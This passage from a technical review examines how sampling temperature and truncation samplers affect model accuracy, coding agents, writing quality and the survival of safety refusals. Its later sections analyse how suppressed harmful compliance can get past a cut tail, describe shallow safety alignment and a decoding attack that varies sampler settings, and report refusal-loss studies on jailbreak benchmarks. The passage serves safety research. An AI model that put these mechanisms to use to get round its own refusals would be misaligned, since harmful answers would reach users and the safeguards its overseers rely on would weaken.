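| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
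| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |

On GSM8K, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B had large drops in accuracy, of 30 and 38 points. Compounding errors could explain this difference between the benchmarks, since MMLU-Pro answers are about twice as long, but MMLU-Pro questions are also harder.

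Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran to the length limit or contained nothing to grade. In the six fragile models, the share of such answers rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong final answer fell or stayed level. One of Llama-3.1's answers starts with a sensible inventory calculation and ends in a string of unrelated words, including "sediment conduit France called coaching".

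An answer can hit the limit because it is incoherent or because the model is long-winded. To distinguish the two, La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, label 152 answers with the source model and temperature hidden. Among the Llama-3.1 answers that hit the limit, all eight from T = 1.3 were labelled as broken down, and all eight from T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished. Llama-3.1 was the only fragile model in this sample, so the evidence of incoherence is less direct for the other five fragile models.

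The share of wrong answers stayed level, but far fewer answers finished, so this also doesn't show that the models' reasoning was unharmed. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1 finished only 19 answers, and 78.9% of them were right, the same as with greedy decoding on those questions. Of Hermes-3's finished answers, 47.7% were right, compared with 64.0% for greedy decoding. In Hermes-3, at least, the higher temperature seems to have introduced errors into some answers that still looked complete.

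Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same base model and differ only in their later training. Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro (95% interval 10 to 29) and Llama lost 38 (28 to 48). Hermes's loss was roughly half of Llama's, though the wide intervals make that ratio imprecise. Later training does appear to affect how much temperature a model tolerates, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that training matters. The study also tested no base models, so it can't show whether preference training makes a model more or less robust than its base version.

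### What truncation recovers

Ten of the thirteen models also ran with top-p 0.95, top-k 40, min-p 0.05 and top-nσ, each applied after temperature. Four of these models were fragile, and at T = 1.3 every sampler improved on plain sampling for all four. The next table gives their MMLU-Pro scores. (The plain-sampling scores differ slightly from those above because the Llama row averages over several levels of numerical precision and the other rows come from a second run.)

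| Model | Greedy | Plain, T = 0.7 | Plain, T = 1.3 | Top-p, T = 1.3 | Top-k, T = 1.3 | Min-p, T = 1.3 | Top-nσ, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 40.0 |

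For each model and benchmark, the best sampler restored accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. La Rosa picked the best sampler after seeing the scores, so a user who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller recovery. With Llama-3.1, top-p would have recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

Greedy decoding beat every sampler in the table. On questions like these, truncation at T = 1.3 recovers accuracy that the user could have kept with a low temperature, so it is useful only if the higher temperature has another benefit.

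On the six of ten models that were robust, no sampler clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. With 50 questions per benchmark, a somewhat larger effect is still possible, and the upper confidence bound on the largest gain is 9 points. At T = 1.0, truncation helped only Llama-3.1. Its accuracy had already dropped by 8 points at that temperature, and min-p and top-nσ each raised it by about 11 points.

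A "robust" model still collapses, but at a higher temperature. In a further run up to T = 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3 and 40 at T = 1.5, while Gemma-3-12B lost 3 and 39 at the same temperatures. By T = 2.0, accuracy under plain sampling had collapsed for both models and Llama-3.1 on both benchmarks. Top-p delayed the collapse in half of the six combinations of model and benchmark, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it throughout the tested range.

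The models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and all ran with "thinking" (long reasoning before the answer) switched off. In a small check with thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, so results for the robust group might differ in that mode. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, but Llama-3.1 had a similar loss of 43 points on a second set from all 14 subjects.

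### Why top-p can fail as a guard

Llama-3.1-8B's default settings truncate only with a top-p of 0.9. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tried these settings in a pilot for a study of refusals at high temperature. Their detector classed 70.5% of the completions as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. The study limited answers to 128 tokens, so even short completions degenerated.

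The detector checks for passages to which a small language model assigns extremely low probability, for heavy repetition, and for too few English words. It will produce some false positives, which might account for part of the 70.5% but hardly for the 99.97%.

Howard and colleagues used vLLM, which applies temperature before top-p. In the example with 10,000 tail tokens, top-p 0.9 then reduces the tail's total probability only from 50% to 44% at T = 1.5. Nearly every second token would still come from the tail, which is too often for the text to stay coherent.

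Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that each sampler kept while ten models wrote stories. With temperature applied first, top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. The median for min-p 0.1 rose from 1 to 14, and the median for top-nσ stayed at 1.

They then tested whether these extra tokens cause the damage. Four models wrote 8,000-token stories, once with temperature applied before truncation and once with truncation applied first, so that raising the temperature could not add tokens to the kept set. A language model scored the text from 1 to 10. At T = 3, min-p scored 1.1 with temperature first and 4.6 with truncation first, the same as its score at T = 1. At T = 2, top-p improved only from 1.0 to 2.7, well below its 4.7 at T = 1, and top-k didn't improve.

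Truncating before raising the temperature therefore fully solves the problem only if the sampler already excludes the tail at T = 1. Top-p still includes tail tokens when the distribution is flat, and top-k still includes them when it is peaked.

Top-p works at high temperatures with some models. With Gemma-4-31B, it still kept a median of one token at T = 1.5, while three comparable models kept between 28,000 and 143,000. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distributions peaked, but they didn't test this. Adding top-k can also help, because it limits how many tail tokens survive at any temperature. The other six models in the refusal study have a default top-k of 20 or 64 alongside top-p. For Llama, Howard and colleagues instead replaced top-p with p-less sampling.

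### Coding agents and long reasoning

Agentic coding is a harsher test than exam questions because an agent issues tens or hundreds of commands to fix a fault in a software project, and one misplaced character can make a command unusable. Roush and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults that counts a fix only if the project's own tests pass. The table shows these results alongside scores from WritingBench, on which six models responded to 555 writing requests and another model graded the responses from 1 to 10.

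| Sampler | Issues fixed, T = 1 | Issues fixed, T = 1.5 | Issues fixed, T = 2 | Writing score, T = 1 | Writing score, T = 1.5 | Writing score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6.85 | 3.71 | 1.26 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% | 6.89 | 4.37 | 2.20 |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% | 6.94 | 6.48 | 5.00 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% | 6.88 | 6.97 | 6.67 |
| P-less | 33% | 49% | 50% | 6.84 | 6.86 | 6.78 |
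| Top-nσ | 36% | 45% | 51% | 6.88 | 6.90 | 6.92 |

At T = 1 the choice of sampler made no clear difference, as in La Rosa's study. At T = 2, agents with top-p, top-k or no cut fixed nothing, and larger Qwen3.5 models gave the same result. (The apparent improvement between T = 1 and T = 1.5 for the stricter samplers may come from the limit of 250 steps, which some agents reached at T = 1. With 500 steps, min-p fixed 46% of a set of 50 issues at T = 1 and 48% at T = 1.5.)

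The agents failed because they could no longer write valid commands. At T = 1.5 on three Qwen3.5 models, top-k agents averaged 15 malformed commands per task, top-p agents averaged 6.6, and top-nσ agents averaged 0.08. Keeping even one unwanted token can cause these errors. Forcing top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens raised malformed commands at T = 2 from 0.06 to 9.6 per task.

Very strict truncation can reduce accuracy in long reasoning. Six models attempted 123 competition mathematics problems, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. At T = 1.3, top-nσ solved 40.2% and top-p 0.95 solved 27.4%. But at T = 0.6, top-p solved 42.4%, the best result at any setting, while p-less, which usually keeps a single token, solved 31.2%. Greedy decoding solved 30.6%, and more than half of its attempts on these problems and a second, similar set got stuck in a loop. Some randomness is useful in long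 reasoning, which was not apparent from La Rosa's short answers, where greedy decoding did well.

The effect of long inputs is less clear than that of long outputs. Roush and colleagues hid 16 values in novels of up to a million tokens and asked models to find them. At T = 1.5 and the full length, models retrieved 75% of the values with top-nσ, 59% with top-p and 48% with plain sampling, although the samplers had done equally well at T = 1. The models were less certain of the answer in longer texts, so a high temperature was more likely to make them sample a wrong token from the tail of the distribution. But when models continued a novel, the gap in quality between samplers was no larger after 128,000 tokens of input than after 2,000.

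Truncation might also help during a reasoning model's training. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, applied a variant of top-nσ to the answers a model produced during reinforcement learning. The variant keeps more tokens when entropy is high, and a controller adjusts its strictness and can switch it off. The paper reports average gains over training without truncation of 1.9, 3.8 and 5.2 points for answers of up to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

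These results are weak evidence of compounding, which would make the benefit grow with length. The gains on the eight scores in the paper's table average about 1.5, 3.1 and 4.5 points at the three lengths, somewhat less than the stated means. Two of the eight scores are from versions of one instruction-following test, and without them the averages are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.4. On programming contests, the truncated version did worse at 8,000 tokens and much better at the two longer lengths. More importantly, the two versions had different weights by the end, so we can't tell from the gains what the same truncation would do for a finished model. Dia tested one model family and didn't compare the method with top-p, min-p or ordinary top-nσ.

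### From correct answers to good writing

A benchmark with one right answer can show that a text has collapsed but not that a story is dull, so La Rosa makes no claim about open-ended writing. The table of coding and writing results shows how much of the pattern holds for those tasks.

The general pattern is the same in both columns. The samplers are level at T = 1, and at T = 2 those that allow very unlikely tokens have fallen furthest. But the size of the loss differs between tasks. Raising the temperature to 1.5 with top-k 50 cut the share of issues the agents fixed from 37% to 3%, while the writing score fell only from 6.94 to 6.48. An unexpected character breaks a command more readily than an unexpected adjective spoils a story. Results from exact tasks therefore probably overstate how much a moderate increase in temperature harms prose, at least when the sampler limits very unlikely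 tokens. Prose suffered more with top-p alone, which lowered the writing score to 4.37.

Language models assigned the writing scores, and Roush and colleagues ran no human evaluation. For their long stories, a second judge model from another developer ranked the combinations of sampler and temperature almost identically, so the ranking is probably not a quirk of one judge, though both could share a bias. Three of the team also wrote the min-p paper, but top-nσ did best here.

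None of the samplers made very long stories good. When ten models had to write 16,000 tokens at T = 1, quality fell from about 5 to about 2.5 with every truncation sampler, and at least 95% of the stories ended in a loop with top-p, min-p and top-nσ. Quality fell in almost the same way with top-nσ at T = 2, so top-nσ prevented the extra damage from the higher temperature but not the decline that already occurs at T = 1.

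The larger gap in the evidence is that neither La Rosa nor Roush and colleagues measured how much answers to the same prompt differed. A user with a mathematics question whose model collapses at T = 1.3 can return to T = 0.7 and lose nothing, but a novelist who wants ten different openings may lose variety by doing so. Top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, so a story can stay coherent at T = 2 partly because the sampler leaves so few tokens for temperature to reweight.

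## Why some suppressed behaviours survive a cut tail

Truncation can keep text readable at temperatures that would otherwise turn it into noise, but it may not keep out the behaviours that preference training made rare, because probability alone doesn't distinguish them from nonsense. Arithmetic is enough to work out what truncation can and can't guarantee. The example distributions are invented, so they show only limits and the direction of effects, and how often a real model misbehaves has to be measured.

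### Where the cut falls

In the distribution with A at 0.90, B at 0.06 and 400 tail tokens at 0.0001 each, A might open a refusal and B a compliant answer. If developers trained the model to refuse the prompt, the compliant answer is the suppressed behaviour. At T = 1, whether it survives depends on the top-p threshold, even within the range of ordinary settings. Top-p 0.8 keeps only A, so no answer can start with B. Top-p 0.95 keeps both tokens and raises the probability of B from 0.060 to 0.0625.

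If the compliant answer opens with one of the tail tokens instead, both settings remove that opening, so it never appears in any number of answers. Plain sampling at T = 1 would produce it about once in 10,000 answers, which gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 answers. Plain sampling at T = 1.5 makes it about 11 times more likely, or roughly one in 900 answers.

Truncation guarantees only that a token outside the kept set has a probability of exactly zero at that step. Every token inside the set, including any that begins an answer the training was meant to prevent, has its probability multiplied by 1/Z, where Z is the set's total probability before renormalization.

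### How three rules treat the second-ranked token

A suppressed opening is most likely to get past a cut if it ranks second. Write $a$ for the probability of the top token and $b$ for that of the second. The three common rules then apply quite different tests:

- Top-k keeps the second token whenever k is at least 2, however small $b$ is.
- Top-p keeps it whenever $a < p$. The value of $b$ makes no difference.
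- Min-p keeps it whenever $b \ge p_{\text{base}}\,a$.

| Top token | Second token | Top-k 40 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | keeps | keeps | removes |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | keeps | removes | removes |
| 0.99995 | 0.00005 | keeps | removes | removes |

If a single token decides between complying and refusing, the last row corresponds to the earlier example in which optimal preference training made complying $e^{-10}$ times as likely as refusing. Top-k keeps even this complying token, although the sampler would hardly ever draw it at T = 1.

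The table assumes T = 1. If 100 tail tokens share the remaining 0.01 in the third row, and the engine applies temperature before the cut, raising T to 1.5 lowers the top token's probability from 0.96 to 0.76. Top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 then both keep the second token, which has a 9% probability after the min-p cut, compared with zero at T = 1. The opening in the last row survives min-p 0.05 only at much higher temperatures, above about 3.3.

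### Heating and cutting together

In the earlier example, A starts with probability 0.90 and B with 0.06. At T = 1.5, the tail holds 0.443 of the probability. Cutting the tail redistributes this to A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities, so B rises from 0.079 to 0.141. The next table uses a min-p cut of 0.05, applied after temperature, because it keeps exactly A and B at all four temperatures.

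| Temperature | A, plain | B, plain | Tail, plain | A, tail cut | B, tail cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 1.5 | 0.479 | 0.079 | 0.443 | 0.859 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.047 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.289 |

Under plain sampling, the probability of B peaks at about 0.084 near T = 1.3 and then falls. Raising the temperature makes a token more likely only while its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. As tail tokens gain probability, they pull that average below B's logit. With the tail removed, B's probability keeps rising towards one half as the temperature increases.

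Cutting the tail also helps the model finish an answer that begins with B. If the tail held 0.443 of the probability at each of the next 20 steps, plain sampling would avoid tail tokens throughout only about once in 120,000 tries. Nearly every answer, whether compliant or a refusal, would collapse into noise. Truncation makes high-temperature text coherent, including text that departs from the trained answer, so the 14% of answers that begin with B can run to the end.

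Cutting the tail doesn't change the odds of answer B against answer A, though. They rise from 0.067 at T = 1 to 0.164 at T = 1.5 because of temperature alone. At T = 1.5, 14.1% of the samples that avoid the tail at this step start with B, whether or not the tail is cut.

This makes it easy to misread a test. Across all samples, the cut raises coherent compliance (B) from 7.9% to 14.1%, which looks like a loss of safety. It also raises refusal (A) from 47.9% to 85.9%, so refusal preservation, which counts an incoherent answer as a failure, would improve a great deal.

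### From one step to a whole text

The factors of 1/Z multiply over a whole text, so even a light cut can have a large effect. With Z = 0.99 at each of 200 steps, a text that stays inside the kept sets becomes about 7.5 times as probable as under plain sampling. Kempton and Burrell (2025) study this product in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* and call it local normalisation distortion, "local" because the sampler rescales each step separately.

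If renormalising scaled the probability of every surviving text by the same factor, it would only make up for the discarded texts. But Z, the share of probability kept at a step, varies from step to step. Suppose a model gives one text a probability of three in a million and another two in a million. If the cut discards nothing at any step of the first text but 5% at each of ten steps of the second, the second's probability rises by a factor of 1.67, making it more likely than the first. Khanbayov and Kurban describe Kempton and Burrell's result as showing that the variation in distortion between texts matters more than its average size.

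The factor of 7.5 applies to each surviving text separately, not to the overall frequency of compliance. The total probability of all answers that begin with B equals the probability of B at the first step, because rescaling at later steps makes the probabilities of the surviving continuations add up to 1. Under top-p 0.95 that total is 0.0625, regardless of later truncation.

The distortion does matter in comparison with rescaling only once, over complete texts. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which discards the same texts as top-k or top-p but keeps the remaining texts in their original ratios. Suppose a refusal is a stock text that loses nothing to the cut, while a compliant answer runs through 50 open-ended steps, each of which keeps 95% of the probability (Z = 0.95). About 8% of the compliant probability is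 left after the cut. Global rescaling would then make 0.5% of all answers compliant, compared with 6.25% under ordinary top-p, because rescaling at every step makes up for the probability that the cut removes from the more open-ended answer.

It isn't settled whether global rescaling would produce better text than the ordinary sampler. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so Gareev and colleagues approximated it by drawing complete texts from the ordinary sampler and accepting or rejecting them in a long chain. They tested this on Pythia, a family of small base models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most configurations, the global version produced text that was shorter, more repetitive and less like human writing. One plausible reason is that under global rescaling every open-ended step counts against a text, which favours short and predictable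 ones. Kempton and Burrell, by contrast, found that the distortion caused by rescaling at each step worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity.

Top-k generally distorts more than top-p. Kempton and Burrell measured the largest distortion for top-k and the smallest for top-p, and Gareev and colleagues prove worst-case limits that are also higher for top-k. Over $L$ tokens, the KL divergence between the local and global versions is at most $L\log(1/Z_{\min})$, where $Z_{\min}$ is the least probability that the rule can keep at any step. For 200 tokens, this limit is about 10 with top-p 0.95 and about 1,430 with top-k 40 and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, though only a model with perfectly flat distributions would reach the top-k minimum. The distortion also shrinks when next-token distributions are peaked, so it is probably small over the wording of a stock refusal.

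### One behaviour can have many openings

Cutting the tail removes tokens, but a suppressed behaviour can begin with many different tokens, including some that also begin the trained answer. For example, "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" both begin with "I", so no cut at the first step can separate them.

The sampler also recomputes the kept set for every new token, based on the text so far. A word with a probability of one in a million at the start of a refusal may be the obvious next word once the answer has gone another way. After the sampler has drawn B, the words that continue B's answer become the most likely, and the cut keeps stray tokens out of that answer as it would for any other.

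Whether a cut can stop a behaviour therefore depends on how training spread the suppression over the text. If the whole ratio of $e^{-10}$ from before applies to one token, that token has a probability of about 0.00005, and both top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 remove it. If the ratio is spread evenly over five choices between two tokens, it is $e^{-2}$ at each choice, and the suppressed token has a probability of 12% each time, which is high enough for all three rules in the table above to keep it. The full suppressed sequence is still very rare, at about one answer in 42,000, but none of its tokens is in the tail. Raising the temperature to T = 1.5 makes the sequence about 16 times likelier, and the cut does not prevent this.

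Cutting the tail is probably a poor way to keep out a blunt tone or a habit of flattery, since each consists of many small word choices that are individually fairly common.

A model can also depart from its usual opening without departing from the trained behaviour. Howard and colleagues studied harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding. Of its 91 greedy refusals, 87 begin "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts left the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these used other refusal wording. The other half no longer matched any refusal phrase on the team's list, though they didn't necessarily all comply. The team sampled with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, so the openings varied even with truncation.

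### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in an answer refusal training changes a model's predictions. They ran 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, through the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token of the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned model predicted much the same words as the base model.

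Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest why training would produce it. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and such an opening prevents most harmful answers even without safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the team started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". By this test, a model that learns to write those few words is nearly as safe as a fully trained one. Reinforcement learning then has little left to correct, because it scores answers that the model itself writes, and if almost all of them begin with a refusal, very few continue into harmful content that it could penalise.

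Two later papers look for the cause in the training gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it, so the later tokens contribute little to learning. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early tokens. If that is right, switching between these methods wouldn't be enough to extend the training to later tokens.

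Qi and colleagues write the probability of a harmful answer as the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. This partly helps truncation samplers, because most cuts at T = 1 remove an opening that training has made very unlikely. But if the opening survives the cut and the sampler draws it, training does little to prevent the rest of the answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

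The team then trained the same model further on 256 examples of answers that start badly and turn into refusals, adding ordinary requests to the training data to preserve the model's usefulness. The 42.1% fell to 2.8%. The success rate of an attack that varies the sampler settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same set of requests.

Depth would help against temperature because a compliant answer would require several unlikely draws. Suppose the model must draw B at each of five steps like the A/B one, and returns to its refusal whenever it draws A. The chance of drawing B all five times is below one in a million at T = 1, and about one in 18,000 at T = 1.5 with the tail cut. Raising the temperature multiplies the risk by 72, compared with 2.4 for a single step, but the resulting risk is still far lower than with one step, where the model would comply in 14% of answers at T = 1.5 with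 the tail cut.

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, so measurements on them don't establish how current models behave. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes today's safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens. It also trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. That model's divergence from the untrained version is spread over the assessment and peaks around the decision. In such a model, the token where the choice of sampler matters would come well into the text.

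A model's internal activations also carry information about refusal and harm. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On all seven models tested, it predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of an answer, and reports that the activations there clearly indicate whether the text is harmful. So a model that has started to comply may still represent the request as harmful. This could explain why some samples that lack the usual opening still refuse in other words.

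Beyond refusals, preference training also seems to affect only some token positions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) looks up how the base model ranks the aligned model's preferred token at the same position. *Nudging* (2024) applies a similar test to Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and finds that the base and aligned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. Predicting what a truncation sampler will do would require the reverse lookup, of how the *aligned* model ranks the base model's preferred token. If that token often comes second with a probability of several per cent, the usual cuts will keep it.

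### What tests should find

At T = 1, turning on truncation should have little effect on how often suppressed behaviours appear, and any clear change should be a decrease. When a single token determines whether the behaviour appears, top-p 0.95 can multiply the probability of a surviving opening token by at most 1.053, an increase too small to detect in a test with a few hundred prompts. It can also reduce an opening token's probability from several per cent to zero.

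At high temperatures, a cut applied after the temperature should increase both coherent refusals and coherent departures, because some outputs that would have been noise become finished answers. Top-p alone should mostly produce incoherent text, because it lets so much of the tail back in. Min-p should produce more readable departures. Top-nσ and p-less should produce little incoherent text and few departures, largely because they often leave a single token and so come close to greedy decoding. In engines that apply the cut before the temperature, raising the temperature should bring back only openings that already survive the cut at T = 1.

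Results should also vary sharply between prompts. Repeated sampling should never produce a suppressed opening if the cut removes them all, but if an opening like B survives at 14.1%, ten samples have a 78% chance of including it at least once. Tests that draw several answers per prompt should therefore show suppressed behaviour on more prompts than tests that draw one. An average over prompts would hide the variation between them.

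Comparing the share of refusals among coherent answers with and without the cut, at the same temperature, would test this account. If the cut removes only nonsense, that share should stay about the same. A higher share with the cut would suggest that stray tail tokens do more than make answers incoherent, perhaps by interrupting a refusal, after which the model recovers and complies.

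## What tests of refusals and other suppressed behaviours show

To show whether truncating low-probability tokens protects refusals, a study must compare runs with and without truncation at the same temperature. Each study below covers only part of that comparison. Most vary the temperature and leave the truncation settings unchanged, so they are better evidence about temperature than about top-k or top-p.

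### Refusals at T = 2 with the tail already cut

Howard and colleagues tested the highest temperatures. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 requests from three benchmarks. A model should refuse 1,300 of these and answer the other 1,350. Most came from WildJailbreak, but these were all plain requests, with no wording designed to get round a refusal. Each model first answered with greedy decoding. The team then sampled ten answers per request at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

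Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged degenerate text. Refusal preservation is the share of requests refused under greedy decoding that the model still refused coherently when sampled, so incoherent answers count as losses. The table combines the three benchmarks, weighted by the number of refusals in each.

| Model | Truncation | Preserved, T = 1 | Preserved, T = 2 | A coherent non-refusal in ten samples, T = 1 | A coherent non-refusal in ten samples, T = 2 |
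|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 94.5% | 90.9% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 96.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 94.5% | 87.0% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
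| Llama-3.1-8B | p-less | 98.7% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

On individual benchmarks, refusal preservation at T = 2 ranged from 83.98% (Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak) to 97.87% (Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench), with a mean of 91.9%. Every run used truncation, but every model still lost refusals as the temperature rose, so truncation does not prevent the loss.

The study can't show how much truncation changes the loss, because it has no untruncated runs to compare with. The nearest thing is the Llama-3.1 pilot with top-p 0.9 alone, in which almost every answer at T = 2 was degenerate. Preservation there would have been close to zero, and so would coherent compliance. Nor can the table rank the truncation rules, since each model ran with only one setting. (Two of the Qwen models also used penalties on repeated tokens, which is one more difference between the rows.)

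Llama-3.1 is the most interesting row. At T = 1 it kept 99.71% of its refusals on JailbreakBench, 99.06% on XSTest and 98.50% on WildJailbreak. At T = 1.5 it still kept at least 97.46% on each, and at T = 2 about 92%. The p-less rule may explain why most of the loss came late. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, p-less still keeps only A at T = 1.5. At T = 2 its threshold falls to 0.037, just below B's heated probability of 0.047, and B enters the kept set with a 20.5% chance of being drawn. A strict rule can therefore behave like greedy decoding up to some temperature and then let the second token in all at once. (This assumes that temperature comes before the cut. Llama was also the only model to use p-less, so the pattern could be Llama's own.)

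Refusals were lost mainly on a minority of requests, as expected if only some requests have a non-refusal opening that survives truncation. Among the harmful requests that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of samples at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every request had carried the same risk, about 47% would have produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, but only 25.1% did. For Qwen2.5, most of this exposure also exists at ordinary temperatures, since 17.2% of refused requests already produced a coherent non-refusal at T = 1 with the fairly strict combination of top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

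The ten runs differed from one another more than expected. Gemma-4-E4B's preservation on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points between seeds, whereas independent draws on 967 requests would give about 1.1. This is probably because requests in the same run shared random numbers. If so, the ten runs contain less information than ten independent ones would, but the model's fall from 94.0% to 86.3% is still far too large to be chance.

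### What a lost refusal amounts to

"Lost" covers three different outcomes: compliance with a harmful request, a reply to a harmless request that the model should not have refused, and noise.

Howard and colleagues give a full breakdown of Qwen2.5's answers to harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding. When temperature rose from 1 to 2, refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5% of samples. Coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% to 6.2%, and degenerate or unclassifiable answers from 0.1% to 1.2%.

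The same model had also refused about 88 harmless requests. These figures and the model's totals imply that at T = 2 it still refused them in only about 72% of samples, so some of the lost refusals are an improvement. But for Qwen3.8, degenerate text made up as much as 7.18% of the answers in one group of WildJailbreak requests, so noise may account for a good part of its low score.

The wording of refusals changed far more than their frequency. The share of Qwen2.5 samples with stock openings, such as "I'm sorry, but", fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. Refusals that matched none of the team's phrase lists rose from 6.5% to 18.5%. A test that searched only for stock openings would therefore have shown refusals falling by 25 points, while the classifiers showed a fall of three points.

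The classifiers make mistakes too. Three authors labelled 50 answers by hand, half of which the panel had called refusals. Their majority label differed from the panel's on five answers, all of which the panel had called refusals. That is a fifth of the refusals in a very small sample, and its effect on the preservation scores is unclear because the same panel also labelled the greedy answers.

Refusal preservation is also biased towards showing a loss. It starts from requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling can only lower it from 100%. A fair measure must also count requests that the model answered greedily but refused when sampled. Llama-3.1 lost 7.9% of its WildJailbreak refusals at T = 2, but its refusal rate on the benchmark's harmful requests fell only from 73.7% to 71.9%. The rate fell much more for Qwen3.8, from 88.3% to 78.7%, and for Gemma-4-E4B, from 85.0%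 to 78.6%. For the other four models, it fell by between 1.2 and 2.6 percentage points.

Temperature should have this two-way effect because it turns a probability ratio $r$ into $r^{1/T}$, so raising it brings the probabilities of two answers closer together, whichever is more likely. Suppose a single token decides between refusing and complying. If a model refuses one request 95% of the time and another 5% of the time at T = 1, it refuses them 81% and 19% of the time at T = 2. In a test with equal numbers of each, the average refusal rate stays at 50%, though each decision becomes less predictable. With nine of the often-refused requests for every rarely refused one, the average falls from 86% to 75%. The measured effect of temperature on "safety" therefore depends heavily on which requests are in the test.

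Qwen3.8's behaviour seems to shift in both directions at once. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, it coherently answered 94.4% of harmless requests under greedy decoding but only 82.8% at T = 2. Degenerate text explains at most 7.2 points of this 11.6-point drop, so the model must also have refused more harmless requests.

A model can also give a harmful answer to a request it normally answers harmlessly. Howard and colleagues took the requests that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and found that between 0.72% (Qwen3.5) and 1.40% (Llama-3.1) of samples at T = 2 were harmful. They call this a low risk, which is true for one answer, but a service that gives many answers would regularly produce harmful ones if its requests resembled those in the test. Ordinary requests probably don't, since many of the test requests were written to be harmful.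 The published figures cover only T = 2, so they don't show how much of the rate is due to temperature.

### Plain sampling up to T = 1

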